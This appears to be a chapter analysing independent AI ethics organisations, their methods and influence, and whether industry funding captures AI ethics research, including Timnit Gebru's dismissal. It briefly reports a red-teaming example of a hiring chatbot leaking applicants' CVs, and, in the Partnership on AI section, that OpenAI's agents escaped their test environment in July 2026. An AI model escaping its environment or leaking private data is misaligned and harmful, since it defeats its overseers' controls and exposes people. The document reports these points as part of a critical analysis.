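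Defenders of police use can reply that face recognition also finds murderers and missing children, and that laws can limit it to serious cases. This is reasonable where courts can enforce those limits. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for a theft he had not committed, after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 by agreeing, among other things, that its officers would not arrest people based on a face recognition result alone. However, Williams had lawyers and learned that software was involved, while many people whose faces the police search will never find out.

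So equal accuracy can make only some uses of face recognition responsible. It does much to justify the technology when people choose to use it to unlock a phone or pass through a gate and have an easy alternative. It does little to justify scanning people who have not agreed and can't refuse, because their main objection is to the scan itself. Guessing someone's sex from a photograph has few uses that would justify the mistakes, so Microsoft was probably right to retire the feature.

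The League supports both improving face recognition systems and refusing some uses of them. In 2019 Buolamwini asked for a moratorium on police adoption of the technology until Congress had set up proper regulation. She and three other researchers have also proposed a federal office for face recognition, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator. The League lists this proposal among its projects. Such an office could set accuracy requirements for some uses and prohibit others, whereas auditors can only publish their findings.

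Without a federal law, a refusal of face recognition applies only to those who make it. In 2021, Minneapolis banned its police from using the technology, but the ban did not stop federal agents from using it there in 2026.

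## Other independent organisations and what they do

Few independent organisations test products as the Algorithmic Justice League did with facial analysis. Others do research for policymakers, work with people affected by AI, sue companies, write guidelines or help specialists find each other, and many do several of these things.

It is much easier to find out what these organisations have published than what difference they have made. Court settlements are an exception, because anyone can read one and check whether the company kept to it. A report may shape a law years later or go unread, and its publisher will prefer to tell funders that it had influence.

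### AI Now and the power of large companies

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who worked at Google, launched the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017. They thought people were treating AI in schools, hospitals and courts as a purely technical matter, so they brought in sociologists, lawyers and historians. In 2018 the institute proposed algorithmic impact assessments, in which public agencies would assess an algorithm's likely effects before using it, publish the results and let outside experts examine the system. Canada's federal government soon required its departments to complete an assessment of the same name, though it may not have taken the idea from the institute.

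By 2023 the AI Now Institute, now independent of the university, was arguing that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* explains why. The largest models need enormous amounts of data, computing power and expert labour. A few technology companies control much of the supply, so new developers turn to them for money and equipment. Microsoft backs OpenAI, for example, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic. Even a successful newcomer therefore strengthens the companies it seems to be challenging. The institute concludes that whether ChatGPT is useful matters less than whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society.

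The dependence is real, but the institute goes too far when it says that attention to individual systems is misplaced. Changing the label that the American health-care software was trained to predict removed most of its racial bias, and such repairs help sick people even if the industry stays just as concentrated. The institute could reply that outsiders had to discover the bias first, and that powerful suppliers can often decide who gets to examine their systems.

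*Artificial Power* also claims that AI has no profitable uses, even on the horizon, and points out that OpenAI lost $5 billion while investors valued it at $300 billion. But a company can lose money overall, as fast-growing companies often do, and still have products that could be profitable.

The AI Now Institute's main work in 2026 is a toolkit for restricting data centres. This fits its argument, because computing power needs land, water, electricity and permits, so a town council can withhold something the largest companies want. For each issue, the toolkit recommends the strongest possible measure, called the North Star, and weaker ones for places where that isn't feasible. It also grades examples of existing and proposed laws as very strong, strong or weak. The institute calls the toolkit a menu because towns' powers vary by state. The institute also works directly with campaigners.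 *The Data Center Storm* (Finn, 2026), a set of workshop slides, lists supporting local action as part of the institute's job, alongside research and spotting openings in policy.

In July 2026 Local Progress (2026), a network of local elected officials, adapted the toolkit into a memo for its members. In the same month New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide pause on large new data centres. The pause can last up to a year and applies to sites that draw at least 50 megawatts. Nobody can credit it to the toolkit alone. Residents were also protesting about data centres near their homes, and *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) lists 17 guides for officials studying the subject, from governments, universities and campaign groups as well as AI Now.

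The AI Now Institute is trying to protect such local powers. In November 2026, its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026) opposed a bill in Congress that the institute said would override them and speed up construction. The institute also said that voters had rejected the AI build-out in that month's elections. Election results are weak evidence for this claim, since people choose a candidate for many reasons.

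### The Ada Lovelace Institute and public opinion

The Ada Lovelace Institute in London also does policy research, but it is best known for surveying public attitudes to AI. With the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, it asked people about eight uses of AI, six of which it had covered in an earlier survey. The full results are in *How do people feel about AI* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025). Asking about specific uses is helpful because someone may welcome AI that looks for cancer but dislike AI that assesses benefit claims.

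The research agency NatCen carried out the survey in November 2024. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that the agency used a probability-based panel, meaning it selected people at random to join. Many online polls rely instead on volunteers, who may be unusually interested in technology.

According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 72% of the 3,513 people surveyed said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the earlier survey. A ten-point rise in samples of this size is too large to be chance.

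Black and Asian people were more concerned about police use of facial recognition than the public as a whole. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) reports that 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people were concerned, compared with 39% of the public. Their concern was reasonable, given that the government's later tests of police software showed higher rates of false matches for both groups.

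In December 2025 the institute published a second poll, in which 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. Hersey (2025) notes in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* that the technology minister had effectively ruled out a general AI bill the day before the poll was published. In *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025), a member of the institute's staff, contrasts this with the Labour Party's promise before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models.

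The institute measured public opinion carefully, but the government did the opposite of what most people wanted. This is not very surprising, because a voter can favour regulation without caring enough about it to vote for a different party. The polls could still matter later, because a minister who claims that the public wants light regulation will have to explain these figures.

### Research with the people affected

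Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021, a year after she left Google. Democracy Now! describes it as a group of academics, activists and engineers. One of its projects, the Data Workers' Inquiry, is about the people who label pictures, rate chatbots' answers and remove violent posts. AI companies depend on this work but usually hire contractors to organise it, often in poorer countries.

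DAIR launched the inquiry in 2024 with the Technical University of Berlin and the Weizenbaum Institute. The inquiry's approach is based on a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880. Data workers do the research themselves, choosing the questions, interviewing their colleagues and deciding whether to present the results as an essay, a film or a podcast. For example, Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, who had moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, wrote about the trauma and drug dependency she found among fellow moderators.

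Workers may tell a colleague things they would hide from a visiting academic, especially if they have signed a confidentiality agreement. However, the participants were not a random sample, and those with the worst experiences had the most reason to come forward. The inquiry is therefore evidence of what can happen to data workers, but not of how often it happens. Workers in the inquiry answer questions about pay similar to those a dataset's creators answer in datasheets, but the workers have less reason to flatter the company.

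The project attracted press coverage but is hard to link to better pay or conditions anywhere. DAIR also tries to help workers use the law. Its *Research & Policy Primers* directs them to guides such as a Berkeley review of more than 350 American bills and laws on technology at work.

Data & Society, a New York research institute founded by danah boyd in 2014, uses social science to study how people build, test and live with technology. Its recent report *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* examines red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make an AI system misbehave. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, whose organisation worked on the report with Data & Society, describes the dispute behind it in All Tech Is Human's *Responsible AI Impact Report*. When the research began in 2023, some specialists dismissed red-teaming of chatbots as ordinary testing, while others suspected that public red-teaming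 events were "safety theater", a show put on to reassure people.

The report recommends debating specific red-teaming designs rather than red-teaming in general. Suppose an employer wants to test a chatbot that interviews job applicants. A security expert might get it to reveal other people's CVs, while applicants might notice that it penalises anyone who took time off to raise children. The employer needs both kinds of tester, and someone with the authority to fix what they find. The advice is useful, but it is not yet clear how many companies have followed it.

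Data & Society's researchers also worked on *Null Compliance*, a study of New York City's law on hiring software. The study came before the state comptroller's review of how the city enforced the law, and may have prompted it.

### Civil rights groups and the courts

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has a stronger means of influence because it can sue companies. Its lawyers helped represent Robert Williams, the man Detroit police arrested after a false match. Its case against Clearview AI had wider effects.

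Clearview had copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites to build a facial recognition database. A customer could upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of that person, often with a name. A 2008 Illinois law forbids companies from collecting such facial data without consent and, unusually, lets individuals sue. In 2020 the ACLU and groups that support immigrants, sex workers and survivors of domestic violence, all of whom may have good reason to avoid being found, sued Clearview under this law. Clearview answered that the photographs were already public and that free speech protected its use of them. In 2021 the judge allowed the case to continue.

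The two sides settled in May 2022. Clearview admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to several restrictions:

- It would permanently stop offering its database to most private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States.
- It would not give access to any organisation in Illinois, including state and local police, for five years.
- It would stop giving individual police officers free trials without their employers' knowledge.

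This settlement is one of the clearest effects any independent organisation has achieved, because it bars a named company from specific practices. A state law also ended up protecting people across the country. But Clearview could still sell to federal agencies and to police outside Illinois, and the five-year ban expires in 2027. The ACLU also needed a law that let people sue over facial data, which most states don't have. The case supports Damon Hewitt's view, in the collection by Akinwumi and colleagues, that state law is critical to holding technology companies accountable.

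The ACLU also holds events on AI, but their effects are much harder to judge. Its *Civil Rights in the Digital Age* (2026) announces the organisation's second annual AI summit, with speakers such as Charlotte Burrows, the former EEOC chair. One stated aim is to position the ACLU as the leading civil rights organisation to consult on AI. A well-attended summit may achieve that aim without changing anything for people whom software rejects.

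The Leadership Conference, a coalition of American civil rights groups, launched its Center for Civil Rights and Technology in September 2023. The centre tries to persuade companies and to prepare other civil rights groups for debates about technology. Its 2026 essays by Akinwumi and colleagues cover disability, housing and voting as well as jobs. Burrows, for instance, warns that wearable devices at work may collect information that reveals a worker's disability, which could break American disability law. She wants employers to ask workers which tools would help them before buying any.

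The centre tells companies that civil rights are "a catalyst for growth". This is sometimes true, since hiring software that overlooks good candidates also harms the employer. The argument is risky, though, because discrimination can also be profitable, and a company that respects civil rights only for growth then has no reason to continue.

### A coalition that includes the companies

The Partnership on AI brings technology companies together with their critics. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and by 2024 it had 126 member organisations in 16 countries. Its board includes people from Apple, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, but also Esha Bhandari of the ACLU.

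In February 2023 the Partnership on AI published a framework for synthetic media, meaning pictures, sound and video that people make or alter with AI. It has separate advice for those who build the tools, those who create the content and those who distribute it. The main demands are that creators get consent from the people they depict and that audiences can tell what is synthetic, from a visible label or information hidden in the file. TikTok, OpenAI, Adobe and the BBC were among the first supporters. All Tech Is Human quotes Claire Leibowicz of the partnership as saying 18 organisations now support the framework.

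Supporters submit case studies of how they apply the framework, and these are the best evidence of its use. The BBC described using AI-generated faces to hide the identities of recovering alcoholics in a documentary. The Canadian broadcaster CBC explained why it had decided not to use AI to disguise a source. The framework is meant to guide such decisions, but the organisations chose which cases to describe, and a careful broadcaster might have decided the same way without it. Leibowicz says the cases also showed where the guidance needed expanding. An outside check of labels on a random sample of synthetic videos would be more informative. European law now requires companies that operate there to do some of this labelling.

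A coalition that needs its members' agreement will find it hard to oppose the products they sell. The digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI in 2020. It wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and said it had found no sign that the partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes.

The partnership has had more visible success with the AI Incident Database, a shared resource it launched. The database moved to a separate non-profit in 2022, and Stanford HAI and many others now use its records, which would be less complete if every company and university kept its own.

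The partnership's newer work concerns AI agents. In a report on detecting failures as they happen, people from the partnership, Microsoft, OpenAI and several research institutes called for automatic monitors that can stop an agent or alert a person. Helping to write the report did not commit OpenAI to any particular safeguard, and its agents still escaped their test environment in July 2026.

### Professional networks

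All Tech Is Human, based in New York, helps people find jobs, mentors and colleagues in responsible technology. Its *Responsible AI Impact Report* surveys the work of several dozen organisations, including most of those described here. The report is useful as a directory but weak as an evaluation, because many of its comments come from people describing their own projects. It cites a survey by Fast Forward, which supports technology non-profits, in which 71% of non-profits that use AI had some process for assessing the risks, while 41% said a lack of technical expertise prevented them from meeting their ethical ambitions. A network like All Tech Is Human can help with this by introducing charities to engineers.

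The Montreal AI Ethics Institute publishes research summaries and a large free report on the state of the field. The newest edition, *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 8)*, edited by Butalid and Wright (2026), appeared in November with the subtitle "Power, Fracture, Resistance". Its contributors range from Cambridge researchers to independent lawyers. The previous edition, *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 7*, by Butalid, Wright and colleagues, had contributors who would rarely appear together at an academic conference, including officers of a Canadian actors' union, a Singaporean official, a manager from a London borough and a former head of the First Nations Technology Council.

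These networks are valuable mainly for what their members do afterwards, which is hard to trace. A network could ask members each year whether they had found a job or a collaborator through it. The answers would be more informative than the size of its mailing list, but they wouldn't show whether the people who were hired went on to make any AI system safer or fairer.

### Work led from Africa

Most of these organisations are in North America or Britain, as are most researchers who study fairness, but the Global Center on AI Governance is a research organisation with roots in South Africa. Its founding chief executive is Rachel Adams. The Center produces the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose first edition, from 2024, compares 138 countries.

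Researchers with local knowledge answered the same questions about each country, using evidence from November 2021 to November 2023. Their local knowledge helped them find the kind of documents that earlier reviews of AI principles had missed by searching in English. They covered 19 topics, including gender equality, children's rights, labour protection and linguistic diversity. For each topic, they looked for government policies or laws, government action, and work by universities, companies and civil society.

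The Netherlands came first, and about two-thirds of the countries scored below 25 out of 100. The researchers also found that having a national AI strategy did not necessarily mean a country protected human rights. This finding is useful because governments often present a strategy as proof that they have dealt with the subject.

A country can score well on the index partly because it has already done serious harm, as the Dutch result shows. In 2021 the Dutch government resigned because tax officials, relying partly on software that scored people's risk of fraud, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. The scandal led to stronger oversight of algorithms, which counts towards a country's score. Because the index measures what institutions have done about AI, finding out how AI affects people would require different evidence.

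The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American group, publishes a similar index of 80 countries with help from more than 1,000 researchers and reviewers. Its president, Merve Hickok, says in All Tech Is Human's report that the index has influenced many national policies. This is plausible because governments dislike poor rankings, but a convincing case would need an example of a government that changed a particular policy and cited its ranking as a reason.

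Masakhane is a community of researchers and volunteers who build language technology for African languages. Its name means "we build together" in Zulu. Companies have neglected most of these languages because there is little digital text to learn from and little profit to make. In 2020 its members published translation tests for more than 30 languages, with contributions from people with no formal training in the subject.

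In a later project, Masakhane's members labelled the names of people, places and organisations in news articles in 20 African languages. Software needs such labels for tasks such as searching documents. When developers have no labelled examples in a language, they usually train the software on English. Masakhane's researchers found that training on the best-suited language instead raised accuracy by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale. That language was often another African one, which developers could use only because somebody had labelled text in it. Unlike a set of principles, the data is ready to use, but speakers will benefit only if someone builds products with it.

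### Comparing their methods

Organisations that advise regulators can have a lot of influence, but it is especially hard to trace. Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who have all led AI Now at different times, advised Lina Khan when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law. In January 2024 the commission opened an inquiry into the investments of Microsoft, Amazon and Google in OpenAI and Anthropic, a subject AI Now had written about extensively. But Khan was already famous for her writing on Amazon's market power and might have opened the inquiry anyway. An adviser's influence also depends on who is in office. AI Now's staff still address Congress, as the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records, but committees don't have to act on what they hear.

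| Method | What it depends on | Clearest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation | A law that lets people sue | Clearview stopped selling to most private companies |
| Publicity | A target that minds embarrassment | Companies repaired facial analysis software after the Algorithmic Justice League's audits |
| Advice to regulators | An official with the power and wish to act | None that can be separated from other influences |
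| Voluntary standards | Companies willing to follow them | Case studies written by the companies and broadcasters themselves |
| Organising | Local powers over something companies need | Pauses on data centres, which many groups sought |
| Shared data and tools | People who put them to use | More accurate software for 20 African languages |

The table is biased towards methods that work quickly on a single target. A lawsuit against one company produces an identifiable result, while a change in how legislators think about monopoly could affect far more people without producing one. Litigation also relies on the slower methods. Campaigners and legislators had to create the Illinois law before the ACLU could sue under it.

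Organisations could test some of their work better than they do. Local Progress, for example, could send its next memo to a randomly chosen half of its members, and to the other half a year later. If the first group's councils passed more restrictions on data centres during that year than the second group's, the memo probably contributed. However, half the towns would wait a year for advice, which is hard to justify where a developer has already applied for a permit.

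## Whether company funding and control compromise the field

Several organisations that examine AI companies have taken money from them. Microsoft gave Data & Society its founding donation, and technology companies set up the Partnership on AI and sit on its board. Many academics also depend on companies for grants, data or jobs. Critics make two accusations about these arrangements, ethics washing and corporate capture, and often confuse them.

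### What the two accusations mean

Ethics washing means using the language of ethics to look responsible without changing what a company builds or sells. Ben Green, in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), adds that the aim is to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would force real concessions. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, applies the term wherever ethics helps a company's reputation but doesn't constrain its decisions. This definition is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on executives' motives, which outsiders can't observe, and outsiders can sometimes find out whether a principle ever stopped a product.

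Corporate capture of a research field occurs when the companies that fund or employ its researchers shape the questions they ask or the findings they publish. This can happen without anyone intending it.

Suppose a supplier of hiring software promises fairness, tests its product properly and still misses a bias. This is an honest failure if the supplier fixes the software once someone points out the problem, but ethics washing if it was never willing to delay a sale over fairness. Now suppose the supplier pays university researchers to study the software. If they choose the questions and publish whatever they find, this is ordinary cooperation. It becomes capture if they would have asked different questions or reported different results had someone else funded them.

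The philosopher Thomas Metzinger helped write the 2019 guidelines of the European Commission's expert group, but he accused the group of ethics washing. He had worked on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. He said industry members insisted on softening them, and the published text listed them only as concerns. The guidelines did not prevent regulation, though, as the EU's AI Act later banned social scoring.

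In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2022) warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing all moral philosophy about technology as public relations. Critics need moral arguments too, for example to explain why self-regulation is not enough.

### The argument for capture

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, made the best-known case for capture by comparing technology companies with tobacco companies. The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

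- Funders and employers can steer research.
- AI companies fund or employ much of the field.
- Their interests conflict with some of the field's possible findings.
- Therefore the field's agenda is skewed in their favour.

The premises show only that companies have the means and a motive, so the conclusion also needs evidence that the research has actually shifted.

### How funders can steer research

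The tobacco industry's research council reported in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the work was good, but lawyers often chose the projects, and they refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. They preferred studies of the basic science of cancer or of other possible causes of lung disease, such as keeping pet birds. Documents from later court cases exposed the motive. Abdalla and Abdalla have no such documents about technology companies, so they do not claim that those companies set out to influence academics.

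Companies can change a field through their choice of whom to fund, even if they never ask anyone to alter a result. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes this as industrial selection, in which companies support scientists whose approach already suits them. Suppose 50 researchers study how to make hiring software fairer and 50 study whether employers should use it at all. A company that sells hiring software funds everyone in the first group and never interferes with their work. If each funded researcher trains two successors and each of the others trains one, then without anyone changing their mind, the next generation will have 100 people working on the first question and 50 on the second.

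Google has used a similar argument in its own defence. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, it questioned a critical non-profit's research because the group had received funding from Oracle, which had an interest in harming Google.

A contract can also give a funder influence that it never needs to use. In January 2019 Facebook promised the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years for an ethics institute, the IEAI, and said the institute would be independent. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* later reported that the contract let Facebook stop the payments, and that the university needed Facebook's consent to replace the director. People who work under such terms have a reason to avoid annoying the funder. The terms don't prove that anyone at the institute avoided annoying Facebook, but a university could have refused them and still taken the money.

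### How much of the field companies pay for

The answer depends on which ties to companies researchers count. Abdalla and Abdalla looked at the careers of computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the acknowledgements in conference papers, while *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (2023) used authors' employers. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) traced recent ties to four technology companies through funding, jobs and joint work.

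| Study | Who or what it covered | Share with company ties |
|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and Abdalla | Academics with at least one AI ethics paper | 19 of 33 had received company funding; 32 of 33 had some financial tie |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Papers at ten leading AI conferences, 2018–2022 | 10% acknowledged company funding |
| *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* | 100 papers from a 2022 conference on language processing | 44 had an author from industry |
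| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 295 social media papers in prominent journals | 49% had a recent tie; 20% showed one in the paper |

The figure of 32 out of 33 includes people whose only tie was an internship or a student grant years earlier. Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish the funding of another 16 ethics researchers. Depending on how those 16 were funded, between 39% and 71% of all 49 researchers had direct company funding. The study left out philosophers, lawyers and social scientists, who probably receive less company money.

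Companies do not seem to have singled out ethics researchers for funding. Among academics working on AI in general at the same universities, 58% of those with known funding had received company money, the same share as among ethics researchers. This pattern could reflect companies trying to influence their critics or simply funding AI research.

People also tend to overstate these figures when they repeat them. Abdalla and Abdalla found that 10 of 17 opinion articles on AI ethics in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with ties to a company. Gnewuch and Ruas describe this as 59% of papers on the subject in top AI journals.

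Company funding appears in 10% of papers and company authors in 44%, partly because of how funding is measured, since employees have little reason to list their employer as a funder. Companies directly fund a minority of AI research, but they employ many of the people who write it. The research they fund is also influential. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers.

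Companies also help run and fund the field's main conference, FAccT. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) found in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* that at least nine members of its steering committee worked for technology firms. Six of the conference's 11 sponsors in 2021 were companies that develop or use AI, and most of the others were foundations.

### Which findings companies have reason to fear

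Many findings about unfair software do companies little lasting harm. When the Algorithmic Justice League showed that facial analysis failed on darker-skinned women, Microsoft improved its software and had a better product to sell. A company has more to lose from evidence that a product should not exist, that training it uses too much energy, or that it harms people in ways the company can't fix cheaply.

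Four employees of Meta, which owns Facebook, gave the US Congress documents that they said showed the company suppressing research on risks to children who used its virtual reality headsets. They said lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data that might attract regulators' attention. Meta replied that any deletions were meant to protect children's privacy.

Even published research can favour a company through the choice of a statistical threshold. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a Meta study of benefits to well-being that accepted p-values below 0.1. In Meta's later collaboration with academics, people who left Facebook before the 2020 election were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015, but a correction for the number of comparisons raised it to 0.076, so the researchers reported no significant effect. Such corrections are good practice, but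 a company looks better than it should if researchers apply them to its possible harms and not to its benefits. Different teams carried out these studies, so the difference may not have been deliberate.

### Whether the agenda is skewed

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 383 safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies with 795 from six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. By early 2025, only the universities were still working on ethics and bias.

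Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes issues in AI use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice. But the figure for universities was only 6%, so company control can't be the main reason researchers neglect these subjects. A better explanation is that nobody outside the companies can see the necessary data, a problem Strauss and colleagues also emphasise.

In social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more company ties than expected in studies of why people share false news, and fewer in studies of how the platforms themselves work. This pattern suits the companies because it directs attention to users' mistakes. Money may have changed what researchers studied, or companies may have funded people who were already interested in users, but either way the public learns less about the platforms.

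A 2021 FAccT paper reports an audit by Northeastern University researchers of Pymetrics's hiring software, which compares applicants' test results with those of an employer's successful workers. Pymetrics paid for the audit, let the researchers see its code and agreed with them on a narrow question to examine. Four of the paper's eight authors were Pymetrics employees, including the chief executive. The audit found that no group's selection rate fell below 80% of the highest group's, and Pymetrics advertised its product as "independently audited".

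The authors disclosed all this in the paper, and said the company had given them complete independence. Young and colleagues doubt that the authors would have submitted the paper if the software had failed, but that is a guess. The audit's scope is a better reason for concern, because it did not cover whether the tests measure ability to do the job, or whether employers should choose people for their resemblance to existing staff. An applicant who heard that the software had passed an independent audit would probably assume that the auditors had checked both.

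There is fair evidence that researchers with company ties tend to study certain topics and ask narrower questions, but much weaker evidence that these ties change their findings. Medical researchers have compared company-funded and independent trials of similar products and found that the company-funded ones more often favour the sponsor. Researchers could do the same for AI by collecting every published audit of a commercial product and comparing the results by who paid for the audit.

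### Critical work from inside companies

Company researchers have written some of the field's most useful criticism. Gebru worked at Microsoft when she and Buolamwini exposed errors in the company's facial analysis software. Buolamwini worked at the MIT Media Lab, which depends heavily on corporate members. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, five of whose nine authors work at Microsoft Research, reports that companies give responsible AI staff limited training and uneven support.

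These examples show that some people with company ties can criticise companies. They are weaker evidence that company researchers can say whatever they like, since outsiders see only the papers that employers allow. In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a survey of people involved in the conference, one participant said that some questions are difficult to ask within industrial research. Another hoped that industry could still contribute, because it has many good researchers.

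Bak-Coleman and colleagues also reject a complete separation from companies, because companies have the data on how people use AI and outsiders would lose a lot by refusing to work with them. But providing access gives companies influence. An expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) noted that much of the evidence from AI labs comes from companies with a business incentive to make their models look robust.

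### The dismissal of Timnit Gebru

In 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's team on the ethics of AI. That year Gebru, Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington and others wrote a paper called *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the large language models that now run chatbots. Google already used such models in its search engine. The paper made four main arguments:

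- Training ever larger models costs a lot of money and energy. The benefits go mostly to people who are already well off, while others suffer more from climate change.
- Text from the internet overrepresents the people who post most and contains a good deal of prejudice. Developers collect too much of it to know what it includes.
- A language model strings words together according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, hence the parrot. Readers may still assume that fluent text expresses somebody's considered view.
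- People can use such models to produce disinformation cheaply.

The authors recommended that developers consider the costs before starting and collect only as much data as they can document. They did not call for a ban.

Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, said the authors had submitted it to a conference without waiting for internal review, and that it left out recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at very short notice. Dean's complaint about missing research may have been fair, but reviewers often make such complaints, and authors usually respond by adding the research, which removing the employees' names would not have done.

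Gebru asked Google to tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She offered to take her name off the paper if Google did this and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise, she wrote, she would agree a date to leave. She also emailed a group for women at Google, accusing the company of silencing marginalised people. On 2 December 2020 she learned that Google had accepted her resignation with immediate effect.

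Google says Gebru resigned, but she says she was fired and had only told the company she might leave later if it refused her conditions. Nobody disputes that Google chose the date and ended her job at once, so "dismissal" is a reasonable word. Tollon and Vallor's history dates Gebru's departure to 2021, but that was when Mitchell lost her job.

About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 academics and other supporters signed a protest letter. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, saying that she had copied confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had reportedly used software to search for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Her case is less clear than Gebru's, because an employer may have good reason to dismiss someone for moving private data, but Google had removed both leaders of the team within three months.

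Google ended an internal inquiry that month and promised to change how it handled some departures and reviewed papers on sensitive subjects. FAccT published the paper in March and suspended Google's sponsorship. In December 2021 Gebru founded DAIR with $3.7 million from foundations. DAIR studies AI together with the people it affects. Gebru was among the winners of the Right Livelihood Award in September 2026.

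The case shows that researchers who criticise their employer may need its permission to publish, and that even senior, highly regarded ones can be refused. Having a co-author elsewhere helped, because Google had no power over Bender. Google's attempt to withhold the paper made it far more famous.

One case cannot show how often companies suppress research. Newspapers covered this dispute partly because it was unusual, but a researcher who quietly drops a paper leaves no record. Leaked documents suggest that the pressure went beyond Gebru, since they show that Google told some of its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams on sensitive topics. The dismissal also does not prove that the paper was right. Its warnings about costs and biased data should be judged on the evidence, as should its more disputed view of what language models can understand.

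### A council and a coalition

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

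Google closed the council because of a row over its membership, not because it gave unwelcome advice, and nobody can know whether Google would have followed the council's advice. The council is therefore a poor example of ethics washing, though critics often cite it as one. Its closure does show how easily a company can abolish a body it created, and Google could drop its promise not to build weapons just as freely.

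When Access Now left the Partnership on AI in October 2020, it complained that the partnership had not changed its member companies. This complaint is stronger evidence because it came from a member. Abdalla and Abdalla quote an earlier complaint by members that no non-profit had any real power there, and that the non-profits' presence mainly made the partnership look legitimate. If these complaints are right, companies were improving their reputations without changing their conduct, which is ethics washing. However, other civil rights groups, including the ACLU, stayed, so not everyone who knew the partnership agreed.

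### What independence requires

Disclosure is the easiest reform, but researchers do it badly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 42% of the 227 social media papers that declared no competing interests had a tie to industry recent enough to fall under the journals' disclosure rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises an article that asked for more evidence before strong regulation. Five of that article's 17 authors had company positions that it did not disclose, and one was Meta's vice-president for AI research. FAccT has asked for more detailed funding statements since 2022. Disclosure lets readers judge a paper more cautiously, but it does not make up for studies that were never done because nobody funded them.

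Researchers therefore need other sources of money. Public funding is one, though the American grant cancellations of 2025 showed how quickly a government can withdraw it. Many independent groups rely on foundations. The Nuffield Foundation funds the Ada Lovelace Institute, for example, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations both supported DAIR and FAccT.

In October 2025 ten American foundations launched Humanity AI, a coalition that promised $500 million over five years, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year for work on jobs, education, democracy, security and the arts, less than half the $250 million a year Google once expected to earn from Project Maven alone.

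The coalition announced its first pooled grants in May 2026. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $8 million for a first group of organisations and $10 million for an open call. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* names some of the recipients. TechEquity, which campaigns to hold the technology industry accountable, and the Partnership on AI each received $500,000, while AI Civics, a project led by Data & Society, received $3 million. The pooled grants come to less than 4% of the promised total, but member foundations also give money separately. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* announces one such set of grants.

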